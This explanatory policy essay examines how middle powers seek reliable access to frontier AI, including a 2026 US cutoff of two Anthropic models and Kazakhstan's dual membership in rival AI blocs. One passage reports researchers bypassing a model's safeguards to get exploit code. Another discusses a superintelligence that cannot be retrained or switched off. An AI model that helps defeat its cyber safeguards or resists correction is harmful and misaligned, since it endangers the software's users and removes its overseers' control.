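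The Paris Call goes further than the September statement in some respects. Its signatories agree to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering misuse and loss of control, and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also commit to independent evaluation and to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. After the meeting, Japan's prime minister supported more technical cooperation but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways.

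Britain, which had not signed the September statement, agreed with Norway on 12 November, but only to "explore" exchanging knowledge about the risks of advanced AI and ways of testing it, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Britain also plans to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. Norway will make frontier AI safety its priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy that year, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

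On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Macron told the same summit in a video message that 18 heads of state and government had now signed the Paris Call. He also argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain market access (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). If governments did this, exclusion from markets would be the Call's first penalty.

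### Market access as pressure

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr had made this argument in more detail in an October commentary for Project Syndicate. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they want middle powers to open their combined markets only to AI companies that accept independent audits and compulsory testing before release. Governments would also share testing facilities, pool money for safety research and set up common systems for reporting incidents. They hope middle powers will bring a joint plan, with red lines for frontier AI, to a summit in Geneva in June 2027.

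The proposed coalition could include India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU. Together they have about 28 percent of world GDP and 29 percent of world population, so they would pass both of the coalition's tests. But India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil were not among the first signatories of a much milder text in September. More than 30 leaders had endorsed that text by the end of October.

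A combined market can give a company a reason to comply when no single country could. Suppose the required tests and the resulting delay cost a company $4 billion a year. It would leave a country where it earns $2 billion a year rather than comply. But it would comply to keep access to ten such countries, where it earns $20 billion in total, provided that one set of tests satisfies them all.

This demands much less than the coalition does. A company can keep its customers by passing the tests, and members can keep buying American AI. That matters to a signatory such as the United Arab Emirates, which is building a large AI campus with American partners and would have to turn against them under the coalition's rules. The United States might still retaliate on its companies' behalf, as it did over Canada's digital tax, but some of those companies have already accepted the principle of independent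 evaluation in Paris.

A test before release would not cover a model that its developer uses only internally. Governments could close part of this gap by requiring access to a company's internal models before it can sell any product in their markets. But a company that believed its unreleased model was close to superintelligence might give up those foreign sales, because it would expect to gain more from the model.

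## The 2026 cutoff of Fable 5 and Mythos 5: relying on a stronger ally

Although middle powers can close their markets to American AI companies, the United States can cut off their access to American AI. In June 2026, its allies lost access to two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Washington's stated concern was China and Russia, but its allies were also exposed because they relied on technology that another government could withdraw in an evening.

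### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes both as versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing software flaws before attackers exploit them. Glasswing had grown to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the EU also negotiated access to Mythos 5 in early June for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

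According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

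Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

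Anthropic later found that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company had an obvious interest in that result. But the order may have had a second reason, which the tests do not address. *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, cites reports that unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models.

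The order was also legally new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had long held that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. The department had also never used its powers over military intelligence to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. According to S&P Global (2026), a senior Commerce official told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. An ally with friends in the State Department or the Pentagon therefore could not count on those friends to object beforehand.

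### What allies lost and got back

ENISA lost its access within days of getting it. The EU then had to negotiate with the White House instead of the company (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026). Britain asked for an exemption, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one (City AM, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). At the G7 summit in Evian, President Macron pleaded with the United States not to keep the best AI to itself (Newsday, 2026). He also led talks on giving "trusted partners" access to such models (Bloomberg Government, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models*, 2026).

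Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, did not blame anyone and thought countries would be at fault only if they failed to diversify afterwards. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*).

The practical harm is hard to judge. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing access had stunted allies' cyber capabilities, and more than 100 American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions. But the models had been out for only three days, and most users could go back to older ones. The cutoff also hurt the United States. Defense One reported that parts of the National Security Agency, which had been using Mythos to test its own networks, lost access.

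American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use it (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). All of those partners were American (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick said his department had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to analyse and approve it (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

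The settlement was between Anthropic and Washington. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique in the Amazon report, and promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them and computing power for research. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Those terms gave allied governments no say in that decision.

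Allies again had trouble getting access in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that the company had declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test the model before release, although it let similar American organisations do so. The institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. ENISA did not have the new model either, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. An ally can evidently lose access because of a company's decision as well as a government's order.

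Anthropic's inability to check nationality probably helped the allies in June. Because the company had to disable the models for everyone, American businesses and agencies wanted the order lifted as much as foreigners did. If it had been able to screen users, only foreigners would have lost access, and Washington would have faced much less pressure at home. The partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June followed roughly that pattern. Better identity checks would make it easier to keep a model from Chinese intelligence, but also to cut off an ally.

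### The Vassal's Wager

The proponents of the middle-power coalition against superintelligence call relying on one superpower in an AI race the "Vassal's Wager". They expect middle powers that can neither compete in the race nor stop it to fall back on this strategy. The wager succeeds only if the patron wins the race without a ruinous war between the superpowers, keeps control of the superintelligence it builds, and then respects the sovereignty of an ally it no longer needs.

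All three conditions have to hold, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose the patron has a 60 percent chance of winning without such a war, a 70 percent chance of keeping control if it wins, and a 50 percent chance of respecting its ally after that. The bet then pays off with probability

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21, or 21 percent.

Even if each chance were 80 percent, the result would be only 51 percent. The figures are illustrative, but because the chances are multiplied, bargaining can gain an ally only so much. A perfect guarantee of good treatment would raise the last factor to 1 and the total to 42 percent, without making the patron more likely to win or to control its AI.

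An ally that helps its patron race may not improve its own chances. If its support raised the patron's chance of winning from 60 to 70 percent, but the faster pace lowered the chance of keeping control from 70 to 60 percent, the combined chance would stay at 42 percent.

Staying neutral is risky too, because a neutral state would also suffer if the winner lost control of its AI. Say the other superpower has a 30 percent chance of winning and is equally likely to keep control. A neutral state might expect respect from the first superpower with probability 0.3 and from the second with probability 0.2. Its chance of a good outcome is then

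(0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2) × 0.7 ≈ 0.17.

The ally does slightly better, at 21 percent, even if it has no chance under the other superpower. But if the first superpower is 40 percent likely to respect neutrals, the two choices are equally good. Allying with one superpower is therefore worthwhile only if it treats loyal states noticeably better than neutral ones. The exception is a state that can win favour from both sides, as Kazakhstan hopes to do by joining both AI blocs.

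The June cutoff shows that an American government would suspend its allies' access without consulting them, even while it still needed their help with chips and intelligence. It would probably take no more care once it no longer needed that help. The cutoff does not show that the United States would dominate its allies if it could, because the government did not single them out and restored their access to Fable 5 in under three weeks.

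### Access agreements and exits

A contract with Anthropic could not have kept the models running in June, because the company had to obey the order. The University of Surrey therefore recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such an agreement could require notice before a suspension, limit the grounds for it and let hospitals or power companies keep a model while they switch to another. It could also exempt named allies from restrictions aimed at an adversary. The United States could still break the agreement, but it would have to do so openly, and officials would have to consider allies before signing an order.

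G7 leaders discussed something similar in Evian. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI asked them for an American-led coalition with agreed rules on access to advanced models, according to the German Marshall Fund. Chatham House warned that a scheme for trusted partners would make other countries more afraid of a gap between those with access and those without. A trusted partner would also have to worry about losing that status, which might make it reluctant to disagree with Washington on other issues.

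An agreement is easier to enforce if the weaker side can leave. In February 2026, a Chatham House research paper, *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, listed alignment with one of the AI superpowers among four strategies for middle powers. An aligned country can keep its own data and write software that works with several companies' models, so that losing one model causes a short disruption rather than a collapse. Brookings, an American think tank, likewise recommends enough portability and choice to keep dependence from becoming subordination. Switching models works for customer service or translation, where an older model is good enough, but less well for defending a power grid against an attacker who has the newest one.

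### Data centres, adoption and investment

Among other options, Forethought suggests that middle powers could secure access to frontier AI by letting American companies build secure data centres in allied countries in return for a guarantee of access. Forethought argues that the companies would benefit too, because facilities abroad would give them more bargaining power with their own government.

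But a data centre in France or Japan would not have kept Fable 5 running. The order restricted transfers within foreign countries as well as exports to them, and it applied to people based on their nationality. The host government could have seized the building, but without the company's help it might not have been able to run the model, let alone update it. A reader of Forethought's post noted that DeepMind is still a British-registered company, which Britain could take over in an extreme case. Its American parent, Google, would then presumably withhold the chips and computing power DeepMind depends on.

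Forethought also suggests that middle powers adopt AI widely, so that American companies would lose a lot of revenue by cutting them off. It also suggests that they buy large stakes in those companies once they go public. At the G7, Macron warned that AI companies might lose value if they could switch off access like a light.

Both methods influence companies more than governments. Anthropic already wanted to keep its foreign customers in June, but it obeyed the order even though it called it a misunderstanding. Investors and customers could still help indirectly if the company lobbied Washington on their behalf, but adoption also increases what the ally has to lose. If an ally doubled its use of a model, a cutoff might cost the company twice as much revenue, but it might also halt twice as many of the ally's offices and factories.

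The case for seeking access is economic. A Forethought writer hopes that AI companies will keep only a small part of the wealth their models create, because competition will hold down prices and because AI is useful only in combination with factories, expert knowledge, suppliers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If so, countries with reliable access could stay rich without a frontier model of their own. The argument fails if one company pulls far ahead, or if AI no longer depends on existing factories because it can build better ones.

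### Chips as bargaining power

The allies' best source of leverage over the American government is the chip supply chain. The German Marshall Fund lists Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea among the countries that make essential parts of that chain, and argues that no credible system of export controls on frontier AI would work without them. *Challenges to Chokepoints* describes the strategy as trying to become indispensable instead of autonomous. A middle power can control something that AI developers need before they train a model, such as chipmaking machines, or something that makes the finished model more useful, such as automated laboratories.

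Forethought proposes exchanging chips for access. Allies would keep supplying the United States, which would keep its frontier models open to them. Each side could punish the other for breaking the deal, but the United States could do so faster, because access to a model can end within hours of an order. If allies stopped supplying chipmaking machines, factories could keep using the ones they already have. Withholding memory chips would hurt sooner, because manufacturers need a constant supply. Even so, it would take weeks or months to reduce the computing power available to American laboratories, which could keep running the chips they had already installed.

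South Korea and Japan also depend on American troops for their defence. Washington could threaten to reduce that protection if South Korea withheld memory chips, so it might doubt that Seoul would withhold them.

Another objection is that the superpowers could replace their foreign suppliers. Proponents of the middle-power coalition expect the superpowers to have domestic supply chains within a few years. The most complex machines may take longer to replace, since they took decades to develop, but AI that speeds up engineering would shorten the time. If a supplier's bargaining power fell by a quarter each year, about 32% of it would remain after four years. Threatening to use that power would probably speed up the decline by giving the superpower a reason to invest in replacements.

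The ally therefore does best to bargain for guaranteed access early, while the United States still needs Dutch machines or Korean memory. This leaves a commitment problem, because a promise made in 2026 would be hardest to enforce once the United States no longer needed these supplies, which is also when the ally would need the promise most.

### Turning to China

A weaker ally can also threaten to change sides. Forethought thinks this is the only credible alternative middle powers have to depending on the goodwill of the United States. It says that if Washington refused them frontier AI and Beijing offered it, they should be prepared to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. It admits that hardly anyone in politics would consider this today.

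Chinese models are good enough to be a realistic alternative. The Council on Foreign Relations cites estimates that China's best models are about three to eight months behind America's, and the German Marshall Fund reports that they can do most of what Fable 5 does. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. No government can switch off a copy already on a ministry's own servers, although the developer might not release the next version.

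Chinese infrastructure is a bigger commitment. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, warns that middle powers that wait too long may end up accepting Chinese-built systems and economic and political dependence on China. A country that moved its chip exports to China would be making the Vassal's Wager again with a different patron. China would have the same reasons to abandon that country after winning, and the United States would by then be hostile.

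Milder versions of the threat are more believable. A government can let its hospitals run a Chinese model, or its banks a French one, without leaving NATO, and American officials who want the world to adopt American AI have some reason to care. Such a threat may be enough to secure good commercial terms, but it is hardly enough to restrain a superpower close to superintelligence.

### Forethought's two-stage plan

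Forethought's plan assumes that American companies will probably develop superintelligence, and that the United States might then produce as much as 99 percent of the world's output. The plan has two stages, and success at either would be enough. In the first, middle powers use the levers described above to stay as strong as they can while AI is improving rapidly. In the second, they use their remaining strength to get limits on the superintelligence itself.

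Late in the first stage, allies would demand the means to disable American data centres, which they could destroy if the United States withdrew AI access after reaching superintelligence. Forethought credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a research group, and mentions a related proposal to put data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in orbit. The arrangement resembles MAIM, except that a broken promise would trigger the attack and the leader would have agreed in advance to be vulnerable.

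The June cutoff would have been a difficult test for such a deal. Every ally lost access at once on 12 June, which is what the deal is meant to punish. If the allies had reacted that evening, they would have destroyed the computers they wanted to use, and perhaps started a war, over an order that Washington withdrew in less than three weeks. But waiting three weeks during an intelligence explosion might give the superintelligence time to disable the switch. A deal of this kind would at least need a notice period and smaller penalties for short interruptions.

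The second stage begins if the United States still looks likely to dominate the world. Middle powers would first demand a pause or slowdown, but Forethought thinks the United States might refuse and that any pause would be temporary. Middle powers would then demand a superintelligence designed to refuse to crush other countries. It could make the United States immensely rich, but it would never attack middle powers or interfere with their sovereignty. In one variant, it would also have to guarantee them equal access to frontier AI.

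The author's optimistic case for this is that the United States would give up only the ability to seize control of other nations, which is not one of its important goals. In return, those nations would cooperate with it economically and leave its data centres alone.

The same author also explains why it might be unworkable. For the promise to bind, the United States would have to be unable to break it by any means, including retraining the AI, turning it off, building a more powerful replacement, passing new laws or launching a military attack on its data centres. The United States would in effect hand over military and political power to an AI permanently, which the author thinks Americans might consider insane. Other countries would struggle to verify that it had done so. Inspecting the training run would not be enough, because they would need to know who would win if Americans and their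 other AIs fought the superintelligence, which the author compares to predicting the outcome of a civil war.

In practice, the author expects the United States to hand over control more gradually, with no single step that is clearly irreversible. Middle powers could start pushing now for smaller commitments. They could ask to see the rules for how AI systems in the American government behave, or argue that military AI should obey international law.

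The second stage has a drawback that affects the Vassal's Wager. If nobody can switch an AI off, nobody can correct it if its training went wrong. Suppose the design raised the chance of good treatment from 50 to 90 percent but lowered the chance of keeping the AI under control from 70 to 40 percent. The ally's overall chance would be 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.9, or about 22 percent, compared with 21 percent before. The plan helps only if designers can make the AI very hard to redirect without making their own mistakes permanent.

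### What the leader could do to reassure its allies

The United States could make many of these plans unnecessary by earning the reputation for restraint that Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro think a very strong state needs. It has a practical reason to try, because an ally that feels safe will go on selling it chips, while a frightened one will look for another supplier or even consider sabotage.

The easiest step is to make decisions predictable. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law setting out a clear and fair process. Mayer Brown suggests the Commerce Department could publish technical thresholds so developers know which models will need a licence. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that allies will not adopt American AI if Washington keeps restricting access without warning. The German Marshall Fund proposes a permanent transatlantic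 working group to handle disputes that still arise.

Clear rules would have prevented some of the confusion in June, but the United States could change them later. An assurance that it could not reverse would be more convincing. For example, it could let an ally store an encrypted copy of a frontier model in a guarded data centre, with the key to be released if access ended without notice. The ally could then keep using that version whatever Washington decided. China would certainly try to steal the copy, but by accepting the greater risk of theft, the United States would make its assurance believable.

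A stored copy would be a good remedy for another cutoff like the one in June, but it would be obsolete almost at once if AI were making several years' worth of progress every few months.

### A frontier model of one's own

The cutoff also supports the opposite conclusion, that a country is safe only with a frontier model that no foreign government can withdraw. The German Marshall Fund doesn't consider full technological sovereignty achievable or practical, but it thinks the episode strengthened the political case for European alternatives such as the French company Mistral. It expects Europe to move its national security data to European systems first and leave most commercial work on American ones. In June, France's domestic intelligence agency announced it would replace the American company Palantir with a French firm, ChapsVision, for large-scale data processing.

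A frontier model is a much larger project. Soliman estimates that AI computing costs $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, so five gigawatts, the planned size of the Emirati campus, would cost $150 billion to $250 billion. If the equipment lasted five years, the annual cost would be about 0.2 percent of GDP for the European Union and 1.4 to 2.3 percent for Canada, not including electricity and researchers.

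It helps to compare this with the price of insurance. Suppose a country expects to lose access for a full year once a decade, that the loss would cost it 3 percent of GDP, and that a model of its own would prevent two-thirds of the damage. The model is then worth

0.1 × 3 × 2/3 = 0.2 percent of GDP a year.

On these assumptions, the European Union would roughly break even, while Canada would pay at least seven times what the protection was worth. Even a single gigawatt would cost Canada more than the protection was worth. The University of Surrey offers similar but more general advice, urging mid-sized countries to be realistic about the AI capability they can afford and to spend on training people and basic cybersecurity.

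Pooling makes the project affordable. The six founders considered for the middle-power coalition have a combined GDP of about $33 trillion, so five gigawatts would cost them 0.1 to 0.15 percent of that a year. Each member could keep a full copy of the model so that no host government could switch it off for the others, although more copies would increase the risk of theft. The members would also have to agree on what the model may do and who may use it. That may be difficult, since European governments have struggled to build a fighter aircraft together.

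Even a well-funded domestic model would not be as good as the leading ones. *Challenges to Chokepoints* predicts that domestic systems will lag behind American and Chinese ones, and notes that a country with its own data centres still depends on others for hardware and maintenance. Most of the best AI chips are American designs, which the US government already controls more tightly than it controlled access to models before June. A government that built its own model to escape American export controls would still need American permission to buy those chips.

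If a country is worried about another cutoff like the one in June, a home-grown model that lags the leader's by six months or a year may be good enough. Its tax office and hospitals could carry on with a slightly older model, though its cyber defenders would find the lag harder to accept. That model would not be enough for a country worried about superintelligence, because once the leader had automated AI research, the same lag could amount to years of progress, and the model would offer little protection against an ally that broke its promises.

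## Kazakhstan between the American and Chinese AI blocs

A country that fears losing one superpower's AI can seek help from the other without changing sides. Kazakhstan, a Central Asian country of about 21 million people that borders both Russia and China, tried this in 2026 by joining an American-led AI grouping in June and a Chinese-led one three weeks later. In late October it was still the only state in both.

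### Pax Silica and WAICO

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure everything that goes into AI, from minerals and electricity to chips, data centres and models. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed its declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). By September 2026 it had 25 members, including the European Union, with Canada, Estonia and Taiwan as observers, according to *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026), a report by Азаттык Азия, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's Russian-language service for Central Asia.

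NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints the full declaration. Signatories say they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. In return, they intend to keep sensitive technology and critical infrastructure away from "countries or entities of concern", cooperate on screening foreign investment, and build only networks and data centres that such countries do not control. The text does not mention China or forbid signatories to join another AI organisation. It is also non-binding, so the United States has promised only to try to provide this access. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics also call the initiative unfocused and centred on the United States, though he thinks it is still the best available grouping of its kind.

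The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia, Pakistan, Qatar and Russia, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The agreement aims to promote civilian cooperation on AI, narrow technological gaps between countries, and develop common approaches to standards and safety, according to Kazakhstan's legal summary. According to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026), the summary mentions no commitment to share data, provide computing power or buy particular equipment.

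WAICO's members therefore get a say in future rules and take on few visible duties. China gains an institution organised around its view of how to govern AI. President Xi Jinping also promotes Chinese open-weight models as an affordable option for poorer countries. Separately from WAICO, Chinese official grants and loans have supported projects involving AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to a count by the research lab AidData cited by Business Standard.

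A country can formally belong to both, since Pax Silica is mostly about supply chains and WAICO is mostly about rules. Equipment is more likely to cause a conflict. Letting a Chinese company control a major data centre, for example, would go against the Pax Silica declaration whether or not Kazakhstan had joined WAICO.

### What Kazakhstan offers and what it has received

Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's minister for AI, signed the American declaration on 25 June, while Washington was still blocking foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. On 16 July he signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. The next day President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev addressed an AI conference there, opening in Mandarin and speaking ahead of the UN secretary-general. The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan offered to host WAICO's first meeting and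 its regional office for Central Asia.

In *Kazakhstan*, Kassenova (2026) calls the country a "lightweight" by conventional measures of power, but one with assets that others need. Kazakhstan mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 percent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, second only to Canada. It also produces copper, titanium, beryllium and tantalum. Its planned gallium and tungsten projects could reduce other countries' dependence on China, but neither is producing yet. Kazakhstan has cheap electricity for data centres and a site at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city, where it wants to build a "Data Center Valley" of up to one gigawatt.

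Most of what it has received in return is still a plan:

| | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| American side: Data Center Valley | Up to $10 billion, 100,000 AI chips | Planned, with the site under construction |
| American side: first capacity at the site | 186 megawatts | Planned for 2027 |
| American side: two national supercomputers | Nvidia H200 chips | In use |
| Chinese side: direct investment in all industries | $2.8 billion in 2025 | Already invested, according to Kazakh officials |
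| Chinese side: WAICO regional office | No published sum | Kazakh proposal |

The $10 billion and the $2.8 billion are not comparable. The $10 billion is a spending target for one project with Firebird, an American data centre developer that works with Nvidia. By Soliman's estimate of $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for 200 to 330 megawatts, at most a third of the advertised gigawatt. The $2.8 billion is actual Chinese investment, but it covers the whole economy in a year before WAICO existed.

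The chips in the supercomputers are also a poor measure of Pax Silica's value. Kazakhstan was already waiting for an American export licence for the first machine in late 2024, a year before the initiative began, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. The wait shows how much control Washington has over Kazakhstan's AI plans. Kazakhstan also depends on American companies for software, since the two main Kazakh-language models use weights that Meta published. Published weights are much harder to withdraw than chips, however.

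### How hedging works

Kazakhstan calls its foreign policy multi-vector. Kukeyeva argues in *From Balancing to Active Hedging* that this policy became more active after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. She describes six tracks, covering Russia, China, Europe, the United States, the Turkic states and the Gulf. Each track reduces Kazakhstan's exposure to the others. The government also tries to use its seats in international forums for economic and political gain.

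The political scientist Kuik Cheng-Chwee describes hedging in *The Essence of Hedging* (2008), a study of how Malaysia and Singapore responded to China's rise, as pursuing several policies whose effects are meant to offset one another. A state does this because the stakes are high and it cannot tell how a great power will behave. To maximise its gains while relations are good, the state trades with the great power, draws it into regular diplomacy, and supports it on selected issues without accepting its leadership in general. It also limits the damage if relations turn bad by keeping other powers involved, so that no single one can dominate, and by strengthening its own defences without naming an enemy.

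The two kinds of policy are meant to offset each other. A state that sought only gains would move ever closer to the more generous power. If it considered only danger, it would give up profitable business with a power that might never threaten it. Kazakhstan's seat in WAICO brings it closer to China, while American chips and investment keep China from becoming its only source of advanced technology.

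A neutral state stays out of both camps. It could still buy chips and models on the open market, but it would give up any privileges reserved for members. A state that sides with one power accepts its terms in the hope of better treatment, as in the Vassal's Wager. A hedging state makes limited commitments to both sides, so it can gain more than a neutral state, but either side can accuse it of disloyalty.

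Few governments follow any of these policies strictly. Japan is firmly aligned with the United States on advanced chips, but a Japanese professor told Business Standard that the country would not reject cheaper Chinese models for low-risk uses. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain has built a platform on a Chinese open model, and the kingdom also has a deal for Nvidia's chips. Both cases show that a country can hedge through what it buys, without joining rival organisations.

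### What a hedge costs and saves

Suppose a country can choose between two equally good patrons. If it is loyal to one, it receives benefits worth 100 a year, but there is a 20 percent chance that the patron cuts it off. Having no access at all would cost it a further 100, because its banks and hospitals have come to rely on AI. Loyalty is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60.

If it hedges, each patron holds something back and provides only 45. Each still has a 20 percent chance of cutting it off, and if these chances are independent, the country loses both only 4 percent of the time. Hedging is worth

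0.8 × 45 + 0.8 × 45 − 0.04 × 100 = 68.

The hedge reduces the expected benefits by 8, from 80 to 72, but it reduces the expected loss from having no access by 16, from 20 to 4. A country that could easily manage without AI would have less reason to hedge. If the harm from losing all access were less than 50, such a country would do better to choose one patron.

Hedging is no longer worthwhile when the two patrons together provide less than 80, or 40 each. Even with 45 from each, the country should stop hedging once it thinks the chance that one patron will cut it off for disloyalty is above about 32 percent, assuming that patron would still treat a loyal partner as before. A threat can therefore work even if the country thinks the patron probably won't carry it out.

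The assumption in the example that most favors hedging is that the two cutoffs are independent. In a serious crisis, Washington and Beijing might both demand loyalty in the same week. If they always cut the country off together, the hedge would be worth only 52. Hedging would be worse than loyalty if the chance of losing both at once rose above 12 percent.

A second patron must also be able to replace what the first one provides. Kazakhstan could switch many services from an American model to a Chinese one, but it would be much harder to fill a data centre designed for 100,000 Nvidia chips. Its hedge therefore protects it better against losing models than against losing hardware.

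### Washington's objection

On 14 August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of a separate American statement on AI, which Kazakhstan had signed on the same day as the Pax Silica declaration. The draft reportedly warned that a country could not belong to both Pax Silica and initiatives whose expectations conflict with it (Martina, 2026, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race with China*). "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," it read. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the department would send it or whether it would change the text first.

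Paul Kapur, the American assistant secretary of state for the region, visited Astana in late August and expressed concern about Kazakhstan's double membership, according to a local report cited by Азаттык Азия. Tokayev gave no sign of retreating. Around the same time, he told the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Kazakhstan's approach to fair access to AI was consistent with China's, and called WAICO a significant step.

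The State Department later said publicly that Pax Silica could not trust a partner that was also "substantively engaging" in rival initiatives with a different vision of AI. This wording is less strict than the draft letter, which would have ruled out membership itself. Kazakhstan might be able to keep its seat in WAICO if it did little there beyond giving speeches, but its offer to host the first meeting and a regional office would be harder to describe as insubstantial.

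The United States could also punish Kazakhstan without expelling it. In January, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, said that minerals and semiconductors differ in sensitivity. Washington could keep buying Kazakh uranium while delaying chip licences. Kazakhstan could respond by selling less uranium to American reactors, but it would lose income at once, and reactor operators could use their stocks and look for other suppliers.

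Wilder Alejandro Sánchez, a consultant who follows Central Asia, told Азаттык Азия that joining both groupings was not a mistake, but that Astana had probably not expected Washington to draw a red line. He thinks the pressure could easily backfire, because on some issues Kazakhstan would not choose Washington over Beijing. The political analyst Ian Bremmer argues in GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026) that a country giving up its ties with China would be betting on President Trump's policies, which might not last. Kazakhstan would still border China if those policies changed.

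### When the room for hedging closes

Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, argues that whether a country can stay neutral depends on how the superpowers compete. If they treat AI mainly as a product, like oil, a country with money or useful resources can buy from both. If they treat it mainly as a weapon, they will share the best systems only with partners they trust, and everyone else will have to choose a patron or accept older technology. The second outcome is more likely if the best models are far ahead of the next best, chips are scarce, and AI has high military value.

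In the example above, a wider gap between models reduces what the second patron can contribute. If Chinese help fell in value from 45 to 15 while American help stayed at 45, the total would be 60, below the 80 that makes hedging worthwhile. In July 2025, Leicht put open-source leaders such as DeepSeek about half a year behind the frontier. In May 2026, the American Commerce Department estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026). The two estimates may use different measures, so they are weak evidence that the gap has grown.

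The United States can reserve scarce chips for loyal partners, so a hedging country can expect less from it. Leicht expected no major relief from Nvidia shortages through 2026, though he thought Chinese chips or those made by Google and Amazon could eventually weaken this control. Kazakhstan is badly placed while the shortage lasts, since it had to wait for a licence for even one supercomputer.

AI's military value makes a cutoff more likely, because a government that sees AI as a weapon worries that a partner with ties to its rival will leak technology, whatever the partner intends. Kazakhstan can reduce that fear by showing where its chips are and who uses them. It has tightened its controls on goods with both civilian and military uses and tracks their movement electronically. Such transparency helps a hedging state as long as it has nothing to hide from either side.

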